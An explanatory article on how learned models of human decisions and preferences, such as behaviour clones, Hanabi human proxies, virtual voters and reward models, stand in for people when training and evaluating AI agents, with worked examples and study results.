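# Learned models of human preferences and decisions as stand-ins for people in training AI agents

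## What a learned human model is and how it is used in training

A learned human model is a computer model, fitted to data from people, that predicts what a person would do, say or prefer. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use such models mainly as stand-ins for people when training systems that will have to work with them. The system interacts with the model during training, or the model grades its behavior. The system may be a game character that shares a kitchen with a human player, a self-driving car or a chat assistant. How well it later deals with real people depends in part on how accurately the model represents them.

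Learned models stand in for people because training usually takes more interaction than people can readily provide. An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts in them, and it usually improves through a very large number of attempts. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) recorded about 18,000 time steps of people playing a cooperative cooking game together in each of five kitchen layouts. Their agent began by playing with copies of itself. In four of the layouts, it had taken between three and seven million steps by the time it was playing only with a model of a human player.

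Besides its cost, training robots among people raises problems of safety and ethics, as Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*. A half-trained car, for example, cannot safely practise lane changes among commuters. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *MIMESIS* that conversations with real users are expensive and hard to reproduce. A developer therefore cannot easily test two versions of an assistant with the same user.

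### Agents, rewards and language models

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is a number that measures how well things went, such as points for a delivered soup or a penalty for a collision. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, its environment returns a new situation and a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high reward become more probable. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for a little less than immediate ones. The environment is everything outside the agent, and the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explicitly includes humans in it.

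Many agents and many stand-ins are language models. Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It produces a reply by repeatedly drawing from these probabilities. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, such as messages that real users typed to a chatbot.

### Decisions and preferences

A model of decisions gives the probability that a person takes action a in situation s, written p(a | s). A policy has the same form, so the model can take a person's place in a game or conversation. A model of preferences gives an outcome x a score r(x), which is higher for outcomes the person likes better but does not alone determine what the person will do.

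People's decisions about retirement saving can differ widely from their stated preferences. In *Defined Contribution Pensions*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002) surveyed employees of a large American food company and then checked their contributions in the pension plan's records. Out of every 100 respondents, 68 said they were saving too little. Of those 68, 24 planned to raise their contributions within the next few months, but only three of the 24 did so in the four months after the survey.

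A model of decisions fitted to the pension records would correctly predict that someone with such a plan will probably leave the contribution alone, and a savings assistant built to match those records would change nothing. A model of preferences fitted to the survey answers would score the higher contribution better, and an assistant built to act on those answers would offer to raise the rate.

In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, the economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues distinguish "revealed preferences", the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, from "normative preferences", the person's actual interests. They argue that the two are more likely to diverge when people choose passively, when the choice is complex or unfamiliar, when third parties market the options, or when costs and benefits fall at different times. Several of these conditions apply to retirement saving.

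Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a model "forward" if it predicts actions from a person's goals and beliefs, and "inverse" if it infers goals from actions. Getting from one to the other requires an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that they choose each option with probability proportional to exp(u), where u is the option's value to them. Of the 24 employees with a plan, 21 did nothing, so under this assumption the value of doing nothing was higher than that of acting by ln(21/3), or about 1.95. This implies a firm preference for the current rate, which is the opposite of what those employees reported.

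The survey answers do not settle what people prefer either. Choi and his co-authors warn that it is unclear what people mean when they say they save too little. More generally, *Debiasing or regularisation?*, a paper on "true preference" in behavioural economics, stresses that the preferences people reveal through choices are often inconsistent and vary with features of the situation that should not matter to their welfare. Anyone building a model of preferences therefore has to decide which evidence to rely on.

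### The human as part of the environment

A stochastic game is a standard game-theoretic description of a setting with several decision-makers. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each decision-maker, and a rule T for the probability of each next state. At each step of a game with one person and one AI agent, both observe the state s. The person picks an action h from the policy π_H(h | s), the agent picks an action a from its own policy, and the game moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, h).

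Now hold the person's policy fixed. Averaging over everything the person might do gives a new rule that contains only the agent's action:

T_AI(s′ | s, a) = Σ_h π_H(h | s) · T(s′ | s, a, h)

The reward is averaged in the same way. The result is a Markov decision process, an ordinary single-agent problem, so any single-agent reinforcement learning method applies. Its optimal policy is a best response, meaning the policy that scores highest given how the partner behaves.

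A robot and a person are walking towards each other in a corridor. Each can keep to the window side or the wall side, and the person takes the window side with probability 0.7. The robot gets 1 point for passing cleanly, loses 1 point for a collision, and gets 0.6 points for stopping to let the person by. Keeping to the wall side earns it 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 points on average, and the window side −0.4, so its best response is to stop. The robot can work this out without any concept of a person, by treating the 30% chance of a collision on the wall side as a property of the corridor.

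In a conversation, the state is the transcript so far, and the user's reply determines the next state. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the user, human or simulated, as the environment's transition function.

The reduction requires two conditions. First, the person's behaviour must not depend on anything hidden from the agent, or the agent faces the harder problem of acting on guesses about the hidden part. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies this harder case with an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft. The player knows the plan of the house, and the assistant has to infer it from the player's moves. Second, the person's policy must stay the same. A frozen model meets this condition by construction, but it does not capture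 how people learn what their partner tends to do and adjust to it, a limitation that Carroll's team acknowledges in its own human model.

### The jobs of a stand-in

In the cooking game, the learned model stands in for a human partner. Carroll and colleagues fitted a policy to recorded human moves, a technique called behaviour cloning, then placed it in the game, where its moves became part of the game's dynamics. The partner's individual moves matter because one misread intention can leave both cooks waiting for the same pot.

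Simulating traffic requires modelling a group of drivers. In the motorway setting that Jiang and colleagues use, a human model controls each car around the agent. If every car used the same model of a typical driver, the simulation could match most drivers and still never include one who cuts in. How much behaviour varies across the group therefore matters as well as how realistic each driver is, and researchers measure the two separately.

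A judge supplies the reward but takes no part in the action, so it stands in for people's preferences rather than their decisions. The best-known example is the reward model, which developers train on human comparisons between responses and then use to score an assistant's new responses.

A conversational user, or user simulator, writes the human side of a dialogue. Phan and colleagues define theirs as a probability distribution over the user's next message, given the task and the conversation so far. They train the simulator, freeze it, and then train an assistant through conversations with it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulation for agents, rates users as harder to simulate than web pages or software because users behave unpredictably, have their own preferences and leave much of what they want unsaid.

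A single training run can combine several of these jobs. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) used a learned agent in the human's role during training and separate models to rate the results. Suh and colleagues give a simulated user a stated goal, such as making a text more concise, while the assistant sees only the messages. Other language models, which see the goal, grade the whole conversation. Errors in the simulated user distort the situations the assistant meets, while errors in the judge distort which of its responses are rewarded.

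### Fitting a model to people

The probability of 0.7 in the corridor has to come from data. Suppose that a camera recorded ten encounters and that the person took the window side in seven of them. The usual measure of a model's error on such records is the negative log-likelihood. For each record, take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did, reverse the sign, and average over all N records:

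NLL = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(a_k | s_k)

An action that the model assigned probability 1 adds no error, one assigned 0.5 adds 0.69, and one assigned 0.05 adds 3.00. The table compares three models of the person in the corridor and gives the robot's best response to each.

| Model's probability for the window side | Average NLL over ten records | Robot's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | Stop |
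| 0.70 | 0.611 | Stop |
| 0.95 | 0.935 | Keep to the wall side |

The models at 0.70 and 0.95 both give the window side the higher probability, so both are right seven times out of ten. Only their negative log-likelihoods differ, and by that measure the overconfident model is worse than a coin toss. If the robot were trained with the model at 0.95, keeping to the wall side would earn it 0.9 points on average. With the real person, the same choice would earn it 0.4, less than it could get by stopping.

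Developers fit a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until the error stops falling. In the corridor example, the error is lowest at 0.70, where it is still 0.611 because the person does not always do the same thing. The error is infinite if a model gives probability zero to something a person then does, so Carroll and colleagues counted the probability of the actual move as at least 0.001 when they compared models of human players. Developers also measure the error on records they left out of the fitting, because a model can do well on the records used to fit it by memorising them.

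The same measure applies to language models, which predict the next word instead of the next action. Fine-tuning a language model on users' messages in effect fits a model of their decisions, where each word is a decision. The measure also applies to preferences when the data show which of two outcomes people picked.

Low error on held-back records is evidence of a model's accuracy only in situations like those in the data. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model's data came from and those in which it is used. In the pension study, three large companies at first required new employees to sign up for the savings plan themselves, and 26 to 43 per cent had joined after six months in the job. After the companies began to enrol new employees automatically, with the right to opt out, participation at six months rose to between 86 and 96 per cent. A model fitted to the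 earlier recruits could have described them well but would have been badly wrong about the later ones.

### Predictability and interpretability

Predictability is how well a model's outputs match what people do. The negative log-likelihood is one measure of this, for one kind of situation. It does not show whether the forecasts hold when the person's partner is a trained agent instead of another human, or whether the model still behaves like a person over a whole game or conversation, where each step builds on the model's own earlier steps. It also does not measure how useful the model is for training. Jiang and colleagues treat usefulness as separate from resemblance to human behaviour, since a faithful model may rarely produce the situations from which an agent can learn most.

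Interpretability is the degree to which people can correctly explain what a model computes and why it gives its outputs. For the pension savers, an investigator would want to know whether the model represents them as content with their rate, as slow to act, or simply as likely to keep the employer's default, because each suggests a different kind of help.

A model of human choice can be easy to interpret without predicting well, or the reverse. Expected utility theory, which assumes that people choose the option with the highest average value to them, is easy to interpret, but Ho and Griffiths describe experiments since the 1970s in which people violated its assumptions. They also note that machine learning models of choice, which can predict better, are often uninterpretable. A prediction score also can't show which explanation a model contains. Two models that give the same probability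 to every choice in the pension records have the same negative log-likelihood, even if one represents the employees as satisfied with the default and the other represents them as procrastinating. Their forecasts might differ only after the employer changed the default.

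## Models of human decisions as partners and players

An agent can learn to play a game well through self-play, in which it trains with copies of itself instead of with people or models of people. Its partners and opponents therefore improve as it does. Programs trained largely this way have beaten human experts at Go and the video game StarCraft. Both games are competitive, and Carroll and colleagues argue that success in competitive games is a poor guide to how well such agents will work with people.

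### Why self-play can fail in cooperation

Two small games illustrate the argument. In both, the agent goes left or right, and then the person chooses left or right. Suppose that in both games the agent gets 1 or 8 points if it went left and 3 or 7 if it went right, depending on the person's choice.

In the competitive game, the person tries to keep the agent's score down. Against a perfect opponent, going left earns the agent 1 point and going right earns 3, so it goes right. If the person then picks the wrong branch, the agent gets 7 points instead. If the person errs with probability p, going right earns 3 + 4p points on average, which is never less than the 3 the agent planned for.

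In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score and want it to be high. With a perfect partner, left leads to 8 points and right to 7, so an agent trained with copies of itself goes left. A mistake by the person now leaves both of them with 1 point, the worst result in the game. The agent's average scores are:

left: 8(1 − p) + 1p = 8 − 7p

right: 7(1 − p) + 3p = 7 − 4p

If people are equally likely to err after either move, going right is better once p is above 1/3. If they err only after left, going right always earns 7 points and is better once p is above 1/7. To choose well, the agent needs to know where and how often people make mistakes, and it can learn neither from copies of itself.

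A person can also upset an agent's plans without making any mistake. Many cooperative tasks have several equally good solutions, and agents that train together settle on one of them. Carroll's team gives an example from Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Some agents that had trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which a human partner would have no way of guessing.

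### Cloning human cooks

To test their argument, Carroll and colleagues built the cooking game described earlier, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup they deliver earns the pair 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

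The five kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. Coordination Ring is a loop, so the cooks must agree on a direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it.

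The researchers recruited people online and recorded them playing in pairs. They discarded games that ended early and games that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. Every game gave two records, one for each cook.

For behaviour cloning, each time step in these records is one example, with the situation as the input and the person's action as the answer. Here, 64 numbers described the situation, including the relative positions of the partner, the nearest onion and the pots. A small neural network converted them into a probability for each of the six actions, and training reduced the negative log-likelihood of the actions people took.

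For each kitchen, the researchers fitted two such models, or clones, to separate halves of the games. One was the agent's training partner, and the other, called the human proxy, stood in for a person during testing. If one clone had done both jobs, an agent could have scored well by learning that clone's quirks.

The clones sometimes got stuck, such as by repeatedly walking into each other. Each clone's action probabilities depended only on the current situation, so they stayed the same while it was stuck. The researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. With this rule, most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person in three kitchens, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

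An agent then trained with the frozen clone to learn a best response to it. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often failed to learn to cook, because the clone already earned points without them. The researchers therefore started the agents in self-play and introduced the clone gradually, except in Forced Coordination, where an idle agent would earn nothing and training could begin with the clone.

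### Tests with proxies and with people

In simulated games of 400 steps, the self-trained agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the human proxy. They struggled to match even the plain clone, which was trained without reinforcement learning. The agent trained with the clone clearly beat them and came closer to a reference agent that had trained with the proxy itself. It was also more flexible. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used both pots, whereas the self-trained agent used only the top one and waited beside it while its partner filled the bottom one.

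Small errors in a clone could still ruin a game. The researchers also tested a planning program that searched ahead for the best moves, given a model of its partner. To keep the search manageable, they made the clone and the proxy always take their most probable action. The planner did well when it had an exact model of the proxy, but when it used the clone as its model and played with the proxy, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

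Sixty people then played with the agents, each with only one type of agent but in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-trained ones in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect the advantage shrank because people adapt. For example, the self-trained agents kept to one route to the serving counter, and people learned to stay out of the way. The proxy could not learn, so the simulation probably understated how well self-trained agents work with people.

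The result also depended on excluding some games. The researchers removed 41 that were incomplete or in which participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would react. With those games included, the advantage over simple self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Real users also test a machine's limits, and the clones were trained only on games between people.

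A clone acts more randomly than a self-trained agent, which might instead explain the benefit of training with one. An agent that trains with a clone sees a wider range of situations, and this could make it more robust even if the clone did not resemble a person. Carroll's team thought this unlikely but did not rule it out. They also suggested that self-play might work better if one agent trained across many kitchens, since it would have to learn more general ways of cooperating.

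### Varied partners instead of human data

If variety is what matters, artificial partners can supply it. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method based on this idea, called Fictitious Co-Play. The method first trains a set of agents separately in self-play, from different random starting points, so that they develop different habits. It also keeps earlier versions of each agent, saved partway through training, as examples of less skilled partners. A new agent then learns a best response to the whole collection. Because its partner changes from game to game, the new agent has to watch what its current partner does and adjust.

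When paired with new people, the resulting agent scored significantly higher than both self-trained agents and an agent trained with a behaviour clone. The participants also preferred it. According to TechTalks' *DeepMind RL method promises better co-op between AI and humans* (2021), 114 people took part, and each played 20 games without knowing which type of agent was their partner. Carroll and colleagues had also tried training with a population of agents and got poor results, but their population had only three members, which trained with one another and could converge on the same behaviour.

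Every partner in Fictitious Co-Play learns to maximise the game's score, but people may want other things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient order but the human player dislikes onions and fetches tomatoes. All the partners in their Fictitious Co-Play population cooked onion soup, so the agent trained with them did too. It added onions to the person's tomatoes, producing a soup that matched no order.

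Their alternative gives each artificial partner a hidden reward, a weighted sum of events in the game:

hidden reward = w₁ · (onions picked up) + w₂ · (tomatoes picked up) + w₃ · (soups delivered) + …

The method draws the weights at random, trains a partner to maximise the resulting reward, and repeats this many times. It then removes partners whose games contain much the same events as another partner's. The final pool had 36 partners, about half trained on hidden rewards and half on the game's own score.

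Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is optimal for some hidden reward. This is a weak guarantee, because a reward of zero for every event makes all behaviour optimal. The method can represent only tastes that its list of events can express. Drawing up that list requires knowledge of the game, so some human knowledge still enters the training, even without recordings of people.

The apparent benefit of the hidden rewards depended heavily on the test partner. With the clones from Carroll and colleagues, the new agent averaged 300 points in one role in Asymmetric Advantages, against 283 for Fictitious Co-Play. In two other kitchens, it only matched the best alternative. With a scripted partner that put only tomatoes in the pot, it scored 278, while the other methods scored between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues also found that the clones' games covered only a narrow part of the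 range of human play. An agent could therefore do well with these clones and still be unable to work with a large share of real people.

The same experiments give reason for caution about small differences between methods. The best previously published score for that role in Asymmetric Advantages, with the same clones as partners, was 141. The researchers' own version of Fictitious Co-Play doubled that score without hidden rewards, so implementation quality mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

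Sixty volunteers then tried the agents, in groups assigned to different kitchens. They first explored freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, placing the one trained with biased partners clearly first. When they later played for points, that agent scored about the same as the others in two simple kitchens and more in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with several kinds of order, it averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. None of the agents had trained on human data, so the study supports adding biased partners to a population but does not show how such a population compares with a good model of people.

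### Many kitchens as well as many partners

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) has since tested the suggestion that agents should train in many kitchens, generating 6,000 of them. The method repeatedly returns the agent to the combinations of kitchen and partner in which it scores worst. In five unfamiliar kitchens, the agent outperformed three alternatives when paired with a human proxy, and the paper reports an advantage with real people too. The agent trained without human data, but the proxy used to test it had settings tuned to such data. Developers may still rely on a human model to decide whether a method works, even when the method trains without one.

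*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies both kitchens and partners during training. It cites earlier work by Jha and co-authors, who found that self-play across many kitchens was enough to improve cooperation with people. But agents trained this way could still develop different habits. In the same position in Counter Circuit, holding an onion beside a pot, some tended to move left while others tended to move up or use the pot. In a simpler task, where two agents must meet at the same goal, an agent trained by self-play across many layouts earned about half as much as one trained with varied layouts and partners when both the partner and the layout were new.

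The combined method trains a population of agents by self-play across many kitchens, freezes them, and trains a new agent with them as partners. The new agent also learns to predict the game's next state, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, each participant played with six agents. The new agent had the highest average score, and participants rated it the most adaptable. None of the other five agents had trained with a clone of human players, so the test did not compare the combined method with the approach Carroll and colleagues had advocated.

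*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also trains agents with deliberately imperfect artificial partners. When 40 people played one-minute games with the agents, scores were generally lower than when AI agents played together, which the paper attributes to differences in the participants' experience.

Partners with fixed roles also expose weaknesses in the older methods. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with a scripted cook that filled the pot but left the other player to start it. The self-trained agent fetched a dish about 22 times per game and never started the pot, so it served no soup. The agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play served none either. It is ordinary for a human partner to stick to one job, but even a large collection of artificial players may not include a partner that does.

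### Human proxies for Hanabi

Overcooked gives limited evidence of what human data can contribute, because the original clones learned from so few games. Far more games are available for Hanabi. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online community. They used the games to build human proxies that other researchers can use to test their agents.

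A Hanabi team can score up to 25 points, but three mistakes end the game with a score of zero. Plain clones are vulnerable to this rule because one error can lead to a situation that rarely occurs in human games, and the clone is more likely to err again there. Clones trained on the full three-player data scored zero in 66 to 76 per cent of games when playing with copies of themselves.

The researchers therefore continued to train each clone in self-play with reinforcement learning, while penalising it for moving away from the original. The new policy minimises

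(1 − λ) · L_RL + λ · D_KL(π_clone ‖ π_new)

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and reducing it improves the score. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the clone's. If the clone gives a hint with probability 0.8 and plays a card with probability 0.2, the penalty is 0 for a policy with the same probabilities and 0.83 for one that reverses them. The weight λ sets the balance between a high score and human-like play. When the researchers left out the penalty, the policies were weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

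The additional training cut the share of three-player games that ended with a score of zero to 0.34 per cent or less. Average scores rose to between 20.9 and 23.0 across the four proxies, but the proxies became somewhat worse at predicting human moves. In two-player games, each proxy's most probable action matched the person's 63 per cent of the time, which was three percentage points below the original clone for one proxy and eight below for the other. The proxies were similar to people in how often they gave hints and how much information they had about the cards they played.

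In 2022, researchers used a similar combination for Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances. They searched for strong moves while penalising departures from a model of human play. Dizdarević and colleagues build on that work and on a later application to driving.

For the public challenge, the Hanabi team released only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, to encourage methods that need little human data. Each of the agents below played 1,000 games with the proxies. Prediction error is the negative log-likelihood of moves in held-out human two-player games.

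| Agent | Human games used (two / three players) | Average score, two players | Prediction error, two players | Average score, three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.04 | 1.33 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 / 1,221 | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
| Clone improved by penalised reinforcement learning | 1,858 / 1,221 | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
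| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| Clone alone | 1,858 / 1,221 | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone of the full data | 101,096 / 46,525 | 22.59 | 5.00 | 18.80 |

The clone by itself predicted human moves best but was the worst partner. An agent trained as the best response to the clone predicted human moves poorly but scored 17 points more in two-player games. An agent can therefore be a good partner for people without behaving like a person, as long as it has trained with a model that does.

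With the small dataset, the best two-player agent used no human data. It was trained with Off-Belief Learning, a method designed to stop agents from developing private codes. Human data helped much more with the full dataset. In two-player games, the best response to a clone trained on all of that data came within 0.2 points of the score that the proxies achieved with each other, though this comparison favors the clone because the proxies were built from the same recordings. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, scored at most 9.91 with two players and 14.62 with three, over 100 games per setting. Because the model is old, these results are weak evidence about current models.

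All the recorded games follow this online community's shared conventions, so the proxies represent practised players from one group. When Dizdarević and colleagues published the challenge, the proxies had not yet played with real people. The researchers call such games the ultimate test of their proxies.

### Virtual players and the design of rules

Learned models can also stand in for a whole group, for example to predict how people would respond to a new economic rule. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used such models to design a rule that people would vote for.

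Four people played an investment game. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins, and the other three received the same amount as one another, between 2 and 10. Each player chose how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule divided it among the players. If the rule splits the fund equally, each coin contributed returns 1.6 coins to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it. Everyone is then tempted to contribute nothing and benefit from the others' contributions.

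The researchers trained virtual players on data from about 4,000 earlier participants. Each virtual player was a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one round to the next. Its inputs were everyone's coins, contributions and payouts, and it output a probability for each amount it might contribute next. The researchers adjusted the networks' design based on how well the networks predicted the contributions of 384 other people.

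The networks did not learn to vote. In earlier games, the best predictor of a person's vote had been the payout relative to the coins that the person had received, so the researchers wrote a formula based on it:

P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 · (R_A − R_B)))

R_A is the sum of the player's payouts under rule A, each divided by the coins the player received in that round, and R_B is the same sum for rule B. A virtual player whose total payout was higher under A by one round's coins would vote for A with probability 0.80. The system combined a learned model of decisions with a simple hand-written model of preferences.

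Another network then learned a rule for dividing the fund. In each of 10,000 updates, virtual players played 512 games under the new rule and 512 under a strong rival, and the update increased the new rule's expected votes. Some payouts under the new rule could differ from any in the human data, so the virtual players had to extrapolate. The finished rule rewarded people for the share of their coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

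New participants played under this rule and one of three conventional rules, then voted on which to play again. The AI-designed rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against equal division and 60.8 per cent against a rule that returned each player's own contribution with growth. It won 54.5 per cent against the rule used as its rival in training, which divided the fund according to the share of their coins that players contributed. When the coins were most unequal, it won 47.4 per cent against that rival, which was not reliably different from a tie. In a further test, 62.4 per cent of 244 new players preferred the AI-designed rule to the decisions of people who had trained for about an hour as referees.

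To test whether the human data mattered, the researchers trained a second rule the same way, but with virtual players that had learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. Among 736 new participants, 57.2 per cent preferred the rule based on human data. When players had unequal numbers of coins, the other rule paid mainly the three poorer players, and the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When all players had the same number of coins, the two rules did not differ reliably.

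This is good evidence that imitating people worked better than assuming they maximise their earnings. It does not settle the dispute over Fictitious Co-Play, because the comparison did not include a population of artificial players with varied skills and aims.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, extended the approach to a shared resource that can run out. An AI manager allocates resources from a common pool to four players, who each decide how much to return and keep the rest. The returned resources grow by 40 per cent, up to the pool's limit of 200 units. Because the manager's goal was to maximise the players' total earnings over the whole game, the researchers did not need to simulate votes this time.

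The AI manager trained with virtual players fitted to data from several hundred human games. In the first experiment, 160 new groups played for 40 rounds, 40 under each of four managers: the AI and three simple rules. Groups under the AI manager earned about 150 per cent more than those under the best rule, which allocated resources in proportion to what each player had last returned. Their earnings were also more equal. The AI manager often cut off players who returned nothing, but usually only for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing received nothing from then on.

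The virtual players predicted total earnings, inequality and the survival of the pool very well. Prediction was easier than in the kitchen because each player made only one numerical decision per round. The researchers had also collected the human data under many allocation rules, so the virtual players had learned how people respond when the rule changes.

By studying the AI manager, the researchers found a simpler rule. It divides a share w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned, with

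w = (pool / 200)²²

When the pool is full, the rule gives everyone the same amount. At 190 units it divides about a third of the pool equally, and at 160 units less than 1 per cent. Simulations with the virtual players predicted that this rule would do about as well as the AI manager, although the virtual players' training data included no games played under it. Experiments with new groups of people confirmed this.

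The researchers then retrained the virtual players and the manager with data from 453 more groups. In the next experiment, people earned somewhat more under the new manager than under the simple rule, but inequality was greater. In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings under this manager rose from the first game to the third, so the benefit did not depend on people being new to the game. All participants were from the UK and the US.

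People strongly preferred the simple rule, even in the experiment where the AI manager earned them more. They considered the rule fairer and easier to understand. The instructions may have contributed, since they explained how the simple rule worked but told players only that the AI manager aimed to make them as much money as possible.

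## Models of human preferences as judges

In the investment game, a hand-written formula turned the difference between two rules' payouts into the probability that a player would vote for one of them. Reward models use a formula of the same shape, but their developers ask people to compare pairs of responses and fit scores to their choices, rather than specifying what makes one response better than another. This method suits goals such as a helpful tone, which people can recognise more easily than they can define.

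### From comparisons to scores

HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, is a widely used collection of comparisons. Each record contains a conversation and two possible final replies from an assistant, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that the rater may have weighed accuracy, safety, politeness and clarity, but that the record contains only the rater's choice.

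The usual way to turn such verdicts into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It equals 0.5 when the scores are the same and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person prefers A is about 73 per cent. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability because the formula uses only the difference, but doubling the original scores to 4 and 2 raises it to about 88 per cent. A score of 5 therefore can't be judged good or bad without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

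Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's final layer, so that the model outputs one score for a prompt and response instead of probabilities for the next word. Training then reduces the model's error, measured as the negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the error is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and the adjustment is larger when the model assigned the rater's choice a lower probability. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the error is lowest when A's score is higher by ln(73/27), or about 1 point.

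The formula also lets a reward model rank responses that nobody has compared directly. If people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time, A must lead C by about 2 points, so the formula predicts that people will prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. People's actual choices may not follow this pattern.

### Replacing the rater

Oprea and Bâra credit InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, with demonstrating what is now the standard method for training an assistant on human feedback. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. They then collect comparisons of the model's outputs and train a reward model on them. Finally, the assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

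In the last stage, the reward model scores the assistant's answers, so nobody has to read them. These answers are often unlike any that raters compared, and a high score may no longer indicate quality once the assistant has trained hard to raise it. Developers therefore usually penalise the assistant for moving away from the original language model, much as the Hanabi researchers penalised their proxies for moving away from the human clones. Developers can also use a reward model without further training, to pick the best of several answers that an assistant has written.

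Some methods do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the assistant directly on the comparisons and treats the assistant's own probabilities as an implicit score. The method still needs an assumption about how preferences produce choices, and it leaves developers without a separate reward model that they can inspect and test independently of the assistant.

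A language model can also judge responses without being trained on comparisons. Developers give it the conversation, one or more responses and written instructions about what to look for, and it returns a judgment or a score. Suh and colleagues used graders of this kind to assess whole conversations. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, a language model applies a list of principles, and its judgments replace some of the human comparisons.

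Developers can change a prompted judge's standard just by editing its instructions, whereas a reward model needs new comparisons. But instructions can be interpreted in different ways. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which human raters had wide discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often reached different verdicts. A prompted judge has to resolve the same ambiguities, and if one model judges every response, its interpretation replaces those of many people. Developers can find out whose judgement it resembles only by comparing its verdicts with people's.

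### The noisily rational chooser

Bradley–Terry is a special case of the assumption that made the pension savers look firmly attached to their current rate. In its general form, a Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational, person takes action a in situation s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If two options are worth 2 and 1, a person with β = 0 chooses at random, one with β = 1 picks the better option 73 per cent of the time, and one with β = 3 does so 95 per cent of the time. When β is above 0, the person errs more often when the options are nearly equal than when one is much better.

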